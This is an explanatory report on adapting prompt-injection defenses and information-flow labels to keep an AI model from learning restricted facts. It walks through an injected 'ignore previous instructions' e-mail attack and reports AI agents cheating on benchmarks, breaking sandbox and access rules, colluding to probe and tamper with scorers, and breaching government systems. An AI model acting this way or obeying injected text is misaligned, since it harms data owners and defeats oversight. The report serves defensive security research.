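# Reusing prompt-injection defenses to limit what an AI model learns

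## Agents, injected instructions and reasons to limit a model's knowledge

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it call tools, such as a search engine or a mailbox, and read what they return. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, document or e-mail, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Since 2022, when the attack got its name, security researchers have built many defenses against it, most of which control what information reaches each part of a system. A designer could use the same defenses to keep the model itself from learning certain things. They might not work for this purpose, because the people who built them assumed that the model would not work against the user.

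### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it descriptions of some tools and wraps a program around it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program and the model interact in a loop. The program starts a conversation history with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model answers with either a plain reply or a structured request to call a named tool with particular arguments. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the history and sends the longer history back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a plain reply.

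A model instance's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output. In a simple agent, the context is the whole history, which the program flattens into a single string.

The model can act only by writing a request, which ordinary code carries out or rejects. A search result becomes available to the model only when the program appends it to the history. Code that the model does not control therefore sits both where actions leave the loop and where information enters it.

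### An e-mail that gives orders

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent e-mails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The agent calls the mail tool, and the program appends the messages to the history. In one message, an outsider has written that the agent should ignore previous instructions and send the top e-mail in the mailbox to an outside address. At the next query, the model receives the user's request and the outsider's in one string. If it follows the outsider's, it outputs a well-formed call to the sending tool, and the program executes the call and sends a private e-mail to that address. The attacker only had to send an e-mail, because the agent already had permission to read the mailbox and send mail.

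Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data separately, so that the database engine cannot mistake one for the other. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this fix does not work for language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that designers should limit the damage a model can do when it follows injected instructions.

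Training models to resist injected instructions helps somewhat. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. One research team tested twelve published defenses, most of which had reported attack success near zero, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time using attacks adapted to the defense. Against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, attackers in a coding environment succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues therefore treat injection in an agent with tools as a problem of authorization that depends on which actions the surrounding program permits after the model has read hostile text.

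Criminals already use prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing e-mails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that another firm, Sublime Security, observed on October 22, 2026. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target company and wrote mostly to financial controllers, attaching invoices for about $88,000. The messages looked like ordinary invoice fraud to a human reader, but they also contained an instruction for e-mail agents in white text one pixel high, encoded in characters that do not display.

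### Sources, labels, joins and sinks

Information-flow control is a family of methods, much older than language models, that use rules to decide where data may go. A program attaches labels to data, carries them through every computation, and checks them before the data reaches a sensitive destination.

One kind of label concerns secrecy. Suppose a patient, a doctor and a pharmacist may read a prescription, while the patient, the doctor and an insurer may read the bill. Who may read a letter that draws on both? Only the patient and the doctor, since the pharmacist has no business with the bill and the insurer none with the prescription. A confidentiality label is a mark that says who may learn a piece of data, and here the label of the combined letter is the overlap of the two sets of readers:

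{patient, doctor, pharmacist} ⊔ {patient, doctor, insurer} = {patient, doctor}

The other kind, an integrity label, records how far to trust the sources that influenced a piece of data. Suppose a traveller copies departure times from the railway's timetable and a platform change from a note that somebody taped to the station wall. The resulting plan is no more reliable than the note. With only two levels, combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data (trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted).

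The symbol ⊔ stands for the join, the least label that covers both of the labels it combines. This report calls an ordered set of labels a lattice if any two of them have a join. Data gets its first label at its source. After that, joins can only mark it as more secret or less trusted, unless someone writes a deliberate exception.

Carrying labels from a language model's context to its output is crude, because nobody can reliably tell which sentences in the context shaped a given output. The basic scheme of Costa and colleagues therefore labels each output with the join of all the labels in the context, so one untrusted e-mail among fifty messages makes the next output untrusted.

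The checking happens at sinks. A sink is a place where the program inspects labels before data may enter, and an outgoing e-mail is the standard case. Costa and colleagues give two rules for it:

- The program performs a consequential call only if the request and its arguments carry the label "trusted".
- It sends data out only if everyone who will receive it belongs to the set of permitted readers.

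In the mailbox attack, the first rule stops the forwarding. The request came from a context that contained the outsider's message, so the program treats it as untrusted and refuses it, however persuasive the message was. The program also refuses to send the legitimate summary to the manager, because it came from the same context. Much of the machinery in more sophisticated defenses exists to allow tasks like this one. The second rule does not prevent an injection, but it limits the harm because the private message can reach only people who had a right to read it.

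Both rules apply at the point of output. Costa and colleagues treat a query to the model as harmless and check labels just before tool calls, though they add that a program can check earlier where that assumption is wrong. It is wrong for someone who wants to limit what the model knows, because the model learns information when it is queried. That person would need to check labels before data enters the model's context.

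### An assistant that should not know how the firm pays

Consider an engineering assistant at a manufacturing firm. Engineers ask it which alloy would survive in a pump that carries seawater, whether a cheaper gasket would do, who sells the part. It has tools that reach four sources:

- a materials database
- the public web pages of suppliers
- the firm's internal manual on approvals and payments
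- staff e-mail

The assistant's designers want it to learn nothing about how the firm approves and pays for purchases. That covers who signs off on a purchase and in what order, the amount below which nobody else reviews it, which account the money comes from, and when the auditors visit.

The obvious first step would be to block the assistant's access to the manual entirely, and that may be enough for some firms. E-mail is harder to restrict because a single message can contain both information the assistant needs and information the firm wants to withhold. For example, an engineer's message about a failed weld test may end by mentioning that purchases under a certain amount don't need a second signature.

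A model trained on ordinary web text already knows how companies in general handle purchase orders, and controls on tool results can't remove that knowledge. The designers can withhold the details specific to this firm, which anyone would need to get a particular payment through.

### Why ignorance might be worth having

Knowledge of approvals and payments is almost a tool in itself. An assistant that can send e-mail can reach anyone in the firm, but getting money moved depends on knowing who can release a payment and what a routine request looks like. The invoice fraud that Trent describes required no special access. The senders had e-mail and a fair idea of who handles payments and whose name would persuade them. A system with a mailbox and the same knowledge would have the same means, whether an attacker had hijacked it or it was pursuing some aim of its own.

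The more general argument comes from research on advanced AI. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) urged researchers to put more work into systems that do not model people, meaning systems that have not learned what humans approve of or how they respond. One of their reasons is that modeling people can help a system manipulate them. A system that hides its activity or looks for a way into secure computers does better if it can predict what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant are writing about psychology, but their argument extends easily to institutions, because an approval procedure consists of people and rules about when they look, and someone who knows the rules needs to guess less about the people.

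Kumar and Garrabrant's other main reason is that a system's work is harder to check when the system knows about its reviewers. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and the plans look good to human reviewers. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, their approval is decent evidence that the plans are good. If it has a model of what they approve, some of its effort may have gone into pleasing them, and their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. Similarly, once the engineering assistant has learned that nobody reviews orders below a certain sum, a proposal just under that sum is no longer good evidence of what the part should cost.

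A related proposal, STEM AI, is more drastic. Developers would train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that its reasoning stays within those subjects. A model that had not learned how humans behave would be worse at deceiving them. It would also be much less useful, because it could do only technical work. It could not help with AI safety research, since its own safety would depend on never reasoning about humans. The restriction might also fail, because the model could still build other models that reason about more than technical problems.

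Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want, and that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about whoever set them. They also think the choice is close to all-or-nothing, between modeling humans very well and not modeling them at all, and that it should be made early.

By that standard, the engineering assistant is a compromise that Kumar and Garrabrant do not recommend. It runs on a general model with extensive knowledge about people, and its designers withhold only one narrow body of fact. It therefore lacks most of the protection they hoped for, and it could still flatter an engineer. The remaining protection is that the assistant would have to guess at the firm's controls, and people tend to notice wrong guesses about who signs what.

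Other designers want to limit a model's knowledge for reasons unrelated to the system's own aims. Some worry that users will misuse it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* discusses knowledge such as virology, which can help someone make a vaccine or a pathogen, and notes that a determined attacker may talk a model past its refusals. Others want to protect privacy or copyright, or to comply with a legal request to delete someone's data.

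### What filtered training leaves open

The natural time to limit what a model knows is during training, and this works rather well for some kinds of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. The filtering did not harm the models' general abilities, and they stayed largely ignorant of the subject even after an attacker tried to teach it to them with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

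O'Brien and colleagues then had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, choosing questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in their context, so the filter had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. The result probably understates what a current model can do with text in its context, because these models were small and were trained only until the unfiltered version got half the questions right on a standard test of the subject.

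One method, circuit breaking, did interfere with reading. It trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, and models trained this way often failed the questions even when a supplied passage contained the answer. But when circuit breaking was used alone, further training on harmless text quickly undid it, and no defense in the study withstood an attacker who combined further training with supplied passages.

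Later work finds the same gap in machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already learned it. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a standard unlearning method and scored how much of the forgotten material the models' answers recovered, first without tools and then with tools such as web search.

| Forgotten material | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After unlearning, with tools |
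|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| Text of copyrighted books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |

On public figures, the model that had "forgotten" did better with tools than the original had done from memory. Chen and colleagues then trained the model with penalties for searching for the forgotten subject and larger penalties for revealing the answer. This lowered the 68.6 to 47.5, a real improvement but still slightly above the score without tools. Their problem was also harder than the engineering firm's, because in their setting an adversary controls the tools, whereas the firm runs its own and can decide what each of them returns.

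Training-side methods keep improving. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during training, and an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore it as after filtering alone. The method Anthropic developed with the research company AE Studio confines each hazardous subject to a removable part of the network. One training run with four such parts gives 16 possible versions of the model, though Anthropic has not used the method in any production model. Both results concern what knowledge is in the weights and how hard it is to restore by retraining. A model can also gain knowledge by reading a document, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, names retrieval from outside sources as a limit on what any training-time method can guarantee.

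Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that an agent may get information from a persistent memory as well as from its weights and tools. A fact from one conversation can survive there in a summary or search index after someone deletes the original record. If the engineering assistant keeps notes between tasks, information from a careless e-mail in March could still be available to it in June.

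Filtering has a more basic problem for the firm. The firm's signing rules are presumably absent from any public training set, which leaves nothing to filter. They are also very narrow, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest how a provider might use a model's ability to read. The provider would train the model without the hazardous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and let the model consult the database only when it is working for a trusted user. The engineering firm already has half of this arrangement, since its manual was never in the model and the assistant can learn about approvals only through the loop.

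## When the model is the party to be kept uninformed

A threat model states who the adversary is, what the adversary can do and what the designers want to protect. In the prompt-injection setting, defenses assume that the AI model is cooperative and that some of the data it reads may be malicious. In the knowledge-limiting setting, the data may contain nothing malicious, and the model may seek information that its designers want kept from it. The engineering firm's manual on payments, for example, contains no hidden instructions, but the designers worry about it because it is accurate.

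| | Injection setting | Knowledge-limiting setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who the adversary is | An outsider who wants to misuse the agent's permissions | Possibly the model itself |
| What the adversary controls | Some of the data that the agent reads | The plan: which tools the agent calls, in what order, with what arguments |
| What the designers protect | The agent's actions, and private data that might leave | The model's context |
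| Where the sink is | At consequential tool calls and outgoing messages | Where the program adds text to the context |
| What counts as failure | A harmful call goes through, or private data reaches an outsider | A barred fact enters the context, or the model can work it out from what did |

A program that lets a private message into the model's context can still succeed as a defense against prompt injection, so long as nothing harmful comes out. If the goal is to limit what the model knows, the program fails as soon as the model reads the message, even if the model never acts on it.

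The settings can overlap. An outsider's e-mail may contain an instruction to find out who approves payments, and a hijacked model then searches for that information on the outsider's behalf.

### What the published defenses take for granted

Costa and colleagues, whose system FIDES labels tool results for trust and secrecy, assume that the user's messages, the model, the developer's standing instructions and the tool descriptions are all "trusted and public". These assumptions are a problem when the aim is to limit what the model learns, because a trusted model can be shown any text and public configuration can enter the context unchecked. Suppose the engineering assistant has a tool for submitting orders, whose description says that orders above a certain sum go to the finance director. The model would learn part of the approval procedure before calling any tool. A user could also reveal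 this by typing it into a request.

Costa and colleagues also assume that adversaries do not directly observe queries to the model or its responses. Adversaries can tamper with data from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls, such as a visit recorded in a website's statistics. A model that is itself the adversary reads every query in full. Some of the checks in FIDES would still restrict its tool calls, since ordinary code applies them whatever the model outputs, but they run too late to limit what it reads.

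The mismatch is clearest in designs that divide the work between two model instances: a planner, which chooses tool calls, and a reader, which processes raw data but cannot call tools. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the reader see content from any source because it has no control over actions, so an attacker who hijacks it cannot harm the agent as a whole. This reasoning is sound for injection, but when the goal is to limit knowledge, the design shows a model the very text it was not supposed to see. The reader can send back only numbers, yes-or-no answers and items from a fixed list, because none of these can express an instruction. They can still convey facts, however, such as the sum below which nobody reviews a purchase.

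Narisetty and colleagues describe what they call the standard threat model in this literature. The attacker controls at least one untrusted channel, knows the design of the system and its defense, and can keep adjusting the attack, but does not control the model's weights or the enforcement layer, meaning the code that applies the rules. They list the confidentiality of data the agent can reach among the things to protect, which means keeping secrets from outsiders while the agent has access to them. All seven of the defenses they compare protect the integrity of actions, but they rate only three as fully covering even this kind of confidentiality.

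Not all of this carries over when the model is the adversary. Assuming that the adversary lacks the weights makes little sense, since the weights produce the plan. Designers should still assume that the adversary knows the defense, because the model may have been trained on published descriptions of it. They also have to keep the assumption about the enforcement layer, because labels cannot constrain an agent that can rewrite them.

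### Cooperative, curious and strategic models

How much protection a designer needs depends on what the model does when information is missing. Designers can sort models into three grades by this behavior, without implying anything about feelings.

A cooperative model works with what the program gives it and does not look for what the designers have withheld. It can still learn a barred fact by accident, for example when the e-mail about the failed weld test ends with the signing limit. A careless tool description or error message can also reveal a barred fact. A designer who thinks only about scheming models will miss these failures, because they can happen without the model misbehaving.

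A curious model takes any information it can access that helps with its task. Suppose an order for gaskets has been stuck for a week, and the assistant's document search covers the approvals manual because somebody forgot to exclude it. A curious model will probably search for the rule that is holding up the order. This failure requires access to the information and a reason to look for it, but no plan for getting around a barrier.

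A strategic model plans its queries to learn information it is barred from seeing. If it cannot open the manual but can ask a reader yes-or-no questions about it, it can narrow down the limit by asking whether it is above 5,000, then whether it is above 2,500, and so on. It could also submit orders of different sizes and see which ones are sent back, or ask another instance with wider access to leave it a note. Leaks that build up from many permitted answers, or from the pattern of refusals, mostly require a strategic model, but an attacker who hijacks a cooperative model can supply the strategy.

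A model's grade can change with the task. The same model may cooperate on an easy task and behave strategically on one it cannot finish.

### Answers left in the repository

Much of the evidence for curious models comes from mistakes in coding benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks take a bug that programmers have already fixed in a real project, give the agent the code from before the fix, and test the agent's repair. The code usually comes with its history, a record of past versions kept by the program Git. If the benchmark's builders forget to cut off that record before the fix, the agent's copy also contains the fix.

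*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports this fault in SWE-Bench-Pro, a widely used benchmark. An agent could find the fix with ordinary commands for looking through a project. The researchers removed the later versions, changed nothing else, and ran the models again. Claude Opus 4.6's first-attempt solve rate fell from 57.45% to 50.58%. Before the removal, it had directly opened the version containing the fix in 4.67% of tasks. GPT-5.4 had done so in 5.33% of tasks, and its solve rate fell by 3.32 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 3.66 points, and the remaining models' scores hardly moved.

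This can take little planning. In one transcript in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was searching the history of Django, a web framework, when it came upon a version that already fixed the bug. It checked whether its own copy of the code had the fix, found that it did not, and wrote an identical patch, including the explanatory comments. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), an agent deliberately searched the history for the original fix before editing anything, then followed what it found almost line for line.

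When the web is open as well, agents use it more than the history. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, examined runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and found that in 57% of them the model had found the finished fix on the public web and reproduced it nearly word for word. In 9% it had extracted the fix from the bundled history. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, found far lower rates in past test records at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Agents succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs on one coding benchmark, and by looking up answers online in 0.3% of logs on a cybersecurity benchmark. Both figures are lower bounds. These rates are not directly comparable with Cursor's, because Hamin and Edelman counted only solutions that succeeded because of cheating, in older records, while Cursor counted lookups by a stronger model. Still,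 it seems wrong to quote a single rate for how often agents look up answers.

It is also debatable how much of this is misconduct. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, points out that reading old versions of a program to see when a bug appeared is ordinary debugging. It counts a leak only if the agent retrieved material that is later than its starting point and about the same issue, and that material influenced its answer. OpenAI writes in the technical report on its agents that most cheating consists of finding answers on public websites or in version history. It adds that people often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts, which makes the boundary between acceptable shortcuts and cheating hard to draw in training.

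### Agents that went further

Cybersecurity tests have clearer rules about what is out of bounds. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system and specifies which parts of the system they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, or probing the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. AISI used an automated monitor that may have missed cases, and its use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

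The largest documented case began in an OpenAI test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone and offline got around both restrictions in July 2026. They found unknown flaws in a service that OpenAI provided for installing software, exchanged notes through it, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. OpenAI attributes this to four patterns: cheating to earn reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Training had encouraged some of this behavior. In one earlier exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original broke through to the hidden copy, submitted it, and received a high reward.

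METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were looking for something other than the solutions themselves, and the goal they stated most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Many already had the right answer but thought the scorer would reject it because they had obtained it by cheating. Agents laid traps that would send back information about the scorer, then recruited other agents to end their own runs and set off the traps.

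This is good evidence that strategic models exist. The agents identified a fact their designers had not given them, devised an experiment to reveal it, and gave something up to run that experiment. But the evidence is narrower than the scale of the incident suggests, because the main model was an internal research prototype running with reduced safeguards, and some agents read the shared notes and refused to take part. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

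The incident is also evidence against relying only on keeping a model uninformed. The agents had read a public paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer checked how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version did not. If they had known that, many would have had less reason to keep attacking Hugging Face. Withholding a fact can give an agent a reason to look for it, especially if the agent knows the fact exists and thinks its task depends on it. An engineering assistant that gets the reply "rejected under purchasing rules" is in this position.

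Other cases involve data portals. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that handles Medicare, the national health insurance. The assignment was routine research, and the agent presumably entered the portal because it seemed a likely place to find the figures. OpenAI took three months to disclose the breach. Forlini's *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calling the situation "obviously unacceptable". ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports a further disclosure, that OpenAI's models had interacted with American government sites in unexpected ways. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*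 (2026) covers four more incidents, disclosed in October, that involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

### Persistence or a wish to know

Most of this behavior looks like over-persistence. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Two months earlier, a training exercise had referred an agent to online files that it could not open. The agent reasoned at length about how to finish anyway, then tried to get internet access through the software service. AISI saw something similar when it misconfigured a test and made it impossible to complete. The model ran code on an outside service to try to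 reach AISI's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. This is consistent with agents being trained to finish the task and taking whatever information that seems to require. It is less consistent with a general drive to acquire knowledge, which one might expect to see on easy tasks too. The main complication is the Hugging Face incident, in which some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group, although the group had formed to pass a test.

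Whether an agent is stubborn or scheming hardly matters to an architecture's guarantee. The guarantee is a claim about what cannot happen whatever the model outputs, and the program that enforces it receives no information about the agent's motive for a tool call. If a stubborn agent and a scheming one request the same page of the manual, both get the page and learn the signing limit from it.

Rules that depend on motive are also hard to enforce. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), which classifies cheating on coding benchmarks, permits an agent to list a project's branches only if its written reasoning shows no intention to cheat. A reviewer can try to apply that rule afterwards, but code that must allow or block the command before it runs has little evidence of intent. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning, and that some considered whether an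 action was cheating and then went ahead.

A rule about the data is easier to enforce. The standard setup in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* deletes the project's history and starts a new one that contains only the faulty version. Removing just the later versions would not always be enough, because an older change elsewhere in the project may show how to make the repair. With the history deleted, no agent can find the fix there, whether it is cooperative, curious or strategic. Agents may still find the fix on the web, which is the bigger leak by Cursor's figures, and a strategic agent may attack the controls that block web access. OpenAI's agents did that, which broke the assumption that the adversary does not control the enforcement layer.

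Motive helps predict which barriers an agent will test and how often. OpenAI is changing its training to reward agents that recognize a broken task and stop or ask for help. The engineering firm could do something similar by letting its assistant hand a stuck order to a person. That would probably reduce the number of attempts, but it wouldn't limit what the assistant could learn from a determined one. The choice of tasks also matters, because an assistant that only answers questions about alloys has little use for the name of whoever signs the orders. If the firm also asks it to get a late order through by Friday, that name is the most useful thing it could find out.

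## Labels for trust and labels for secrecy on tool results

Most of the rules for labeled data date from the 1970s, when computer scientists, many of them working for the US military, had to keep documents with different levels of secrecy on shared machines. *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula's 1973 report for the research organization MITRE, gave a general mathematical model of a secure computer. The Bell-LaPadula rules now exist in many versions. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* reduces them to two rules and presents them alongside two by Biba that protect trust instead of secrecy.

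### Bell-LaPadula and Biba

In Sandhu's notation, *o* is an object, such as a file, and *s* is a subject, meaning a running program. Each has a secrecy label λ and an integrity label ω. A higher λ means more secret (the military scale runs from unclassified to top secret), and a higher ω means more trusted.

| | Bell-LaPadula, for secrecy | Biba, for trust |
|---|---|---|
| *s* may read *o* only if | λ(s) ≥ λ(o) (no read up) | ω(s) ≤ ω(o) (no read down) |
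| *s* may write to *o* only if | λ(s) ≤ λ(o) (no write down) | ω(s) ≥ ω(o) (no write up) |

Under Bell-LaPadula, an unclassified program cannot read a secret file, and a program running at the secret level cannot copy what it reads into an unclassified file. But an unclassified program may overwrite a secret file, because overwriting doesn't reveal the file's contents. Biba's rules are meant to prevent this kind of damage. A payroll program may not read a file that anybody can edit, and a program with a low integrity label may not change the payroll.

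The two columns differ only in the direction of the inequality signs. Sandhu points out that "top" and "bottom" are conventions. If untrusted data goes at the top of the integrity scale, both pairs of rules allow information to move only up, so one mechanism can enforce both.

Each piece of data still needs two labels. If a single label served for both secrecy and trust, a program's label would have to be both ≥ and ≤ the label of any object it read or wrote, so the program could use only objects with exactly its own label. A firm that marks everything either "internal" or "external" has this problem. Internal documents are usually more secret and more reliable than external ones, so one rule would keep external programs away from internal documents and the other would keep internal programs away from external documents.

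### Programs that might be hostile

A program can leak what it reads even when the person running it is honest, so Bell-LaPadula forbids it to "write down", meaning to write to less secret files. In Sandhu's example, Tom lets Dick read a private file but doesn't want Harry to see it. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote. The editor works as expected but also copies the file, without Dick's knowledge, to a place where Harry can read it. Ordinary file permissions don't prevent this, because the editor runs with Dick's rights. Under Bell-LaPadula, if Tom and Dick have secret clearance and Harry has none, an editor that can read the secret file can write only to files that are secret or higher, which Harry can't read.

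Sandhu applies the write rule to programs but not to people. Someone with secret clearance may write an unclassified memo because people with clearance are trusted to leave the secrets out. Programs aren't trusted in this way, since nobody can practically guarantee that every program is free of hidden functions.

When the goal is to limit what an AI model learns, the model is like Harry's editor. It does useful work, but nobody can inspect it well enough to rule out that it is also doing something else. Recent agent defenses have mostly dropped this assumption, even when they borrow from the same tradition. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of mandatory access control, in which users and programs cannot change the rules. The system puts fixed labels on agents, tools and databases and blocks forbidden paths between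 them, but the paper assumes that agents do not exceed their privileges "unless prompted by external adversarial input". That is reasonable for prompt injection, but a designer who worries about a curious or strategic model has to return to the 1970s assumption that the program itself may be untrustworthy.

A defense against injection relies mainly on Biba's write rule, because a process influenced by untrusted text must not change anything important, while limiting knowledge relies mainly on Bell-LaPadula's read rule. Bell-LaPadula's rule against writing to a lower secrecy level becomes important when there are several agents. If the firm also runs a purchasing assistant that is allowed to read the approvals manual, then without this rule it could copy the signing limit into notes that the engineering assistant reads.

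### The lattice in symbols

Costa and colleagues write a ⊑ b when data labeled *a* may flow to a place labeled *b*. This relation is a partial order:

- a ⊑ a
- if a ⊑ b and b ⊑ c, then a ⊑ c
- if a ⊑ b and b ⊑ a, then a and b are the same label

Some pairs of labels may have no order between them, in which case data cannot flow either way. The join a ⊔ b has two properties:

- a ⊑ a ⊔ b, and b ⊑ a ⊔ b
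- if a ⊑ c and b ⊑ c, then a ⊔ b ⊑ c

The first property means that combined data is at least as restricted as each of its parts, and the second means that it is no more restricted than necessary.

The simplest lattices have two points, with public ⊑ secret for confidentiality and trusted ⊑ untrusted for integrity. Sets of people give finer labels, like the reader lists on the prescription and the bill. For integrity, a label can list everyone who could have written the data, and the join is then the union of the lists instead of their overlap:

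{Ana, Ben} ⊔ {Ben, Chloe} = {Ana, Ben, Chloe}

Text that draws on both files could contain a contribution from any of the three possible writers. The order runs in opposite directions for secrecy and trust, because data with fewer readers is more secret and data with more possible writers is less trusted.

A secrecy label can also be a set of topics. The firm might use four: who signs, the review limit, the account, and the auditors' dates. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible labels, and a text that combines two topics has both in its label. Each added topic doubles the number of possible labels, but most combinations never occur. Sandhu cites a military lattice whose four levels and eight categories allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, of which only 21 were in use.

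To track trust and secrecy together, Costa and colleagues pair the labels in a product lattice. One pair may flow to another only if both components allow it:

(i₁, s₁) ⊑ (i₂, s₂) exactly when i₁ ⊑ i₂ and s₁ ⊑ s₂

Two points on each axis give four pairs. The bottom is (trusted, public) and the top is (untrusted, secret). The other two, (untrusted, public) and (trusted, secret), have no order between them.

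### How FIDES carries labels through the loop

In its basic form, the labeled loop of Costa and colleagues works as follows:

1. The program keeps the conversation history together with one label. A user's request normally starts it at (trusted, public).
2. When a new message arrives, the program appends it and joins its label to the history's.
3. The program sends the history to the model, along with the tool descriptions, which it always labels (trusted, public).
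4. It gives the model's output the join of the labels of everything it sent.
5. If the output is a tool call, the program checks the labels of the request and its arguments against the policy, and stops if they fail.
6. Otherwise it runs the tool. The result gets the join of the labels of the request, the arguments, and all stored data that the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written gets the same label.
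7. The program returns to step 2 with the result, and continues until the model gives a plain reply.

Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to find a gasket and order it. The assistant reads a supplier's page, and the history becomes (untrusted, public). It then opens the approvals manual, which is (trusted, secret), and the history becomes (untrusted, secret). When the assistant tries to place the order, step 5 blocks the order because the request is no longer trusted. By then the model has already read the manual, because step 3 sent it the text without checking anything.

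This scheme also reduces the number of tasks an agent can complete when a single untrusted result taints everything after it. Costa and colleagues measured this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with injection attacks. When no attack was present, enforcing the policies on the basic loop cut the share of banking tasks completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, and of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%. The share of travel tasks completed did not fall, because many of their tools may run after the model has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaves. The full FIDES system recovers some of the losses by storing untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass on without reading them.

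Costa and colleagues allow for an earlier check, which would let the program refuse to send the model a history that contains the manual. But the manual would already be in the history, and the history's label never becomes less restrictive, so every later query would fail too. It would be better to check each result before step 2, withhold it if necessary, and let the task continue without it. The assistant would then lose only the barred e-mail and could still use its other tools.

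### Four sources and two rules

Suppose the engineering firm puts its check at the entrance to the planner's context. The secrecy label is "open" if the assistant may know the data and "restricted" if it may not. The manual is trusted because the firm wrote it and controls who can edit it. E-mail is untrusted because outsiders can send it, and restricted because some of it discusses payments. Restricting all e-mail is crude, and labeling data by content could work better than labeling it by source.

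| Source | Trust | Secrecy | Integrity rule | Secrecy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials database | Trusted | Open | Admits | Admits |
| Suppliers' web pages | Untrusted | Open | Keeps out | Admits |
| Manual on approvals and payments | Trusted | Restricted | Admits | Keeps out |
| Staff e-mail | Untrusted | Restricted | Keeps out | Keeps out |

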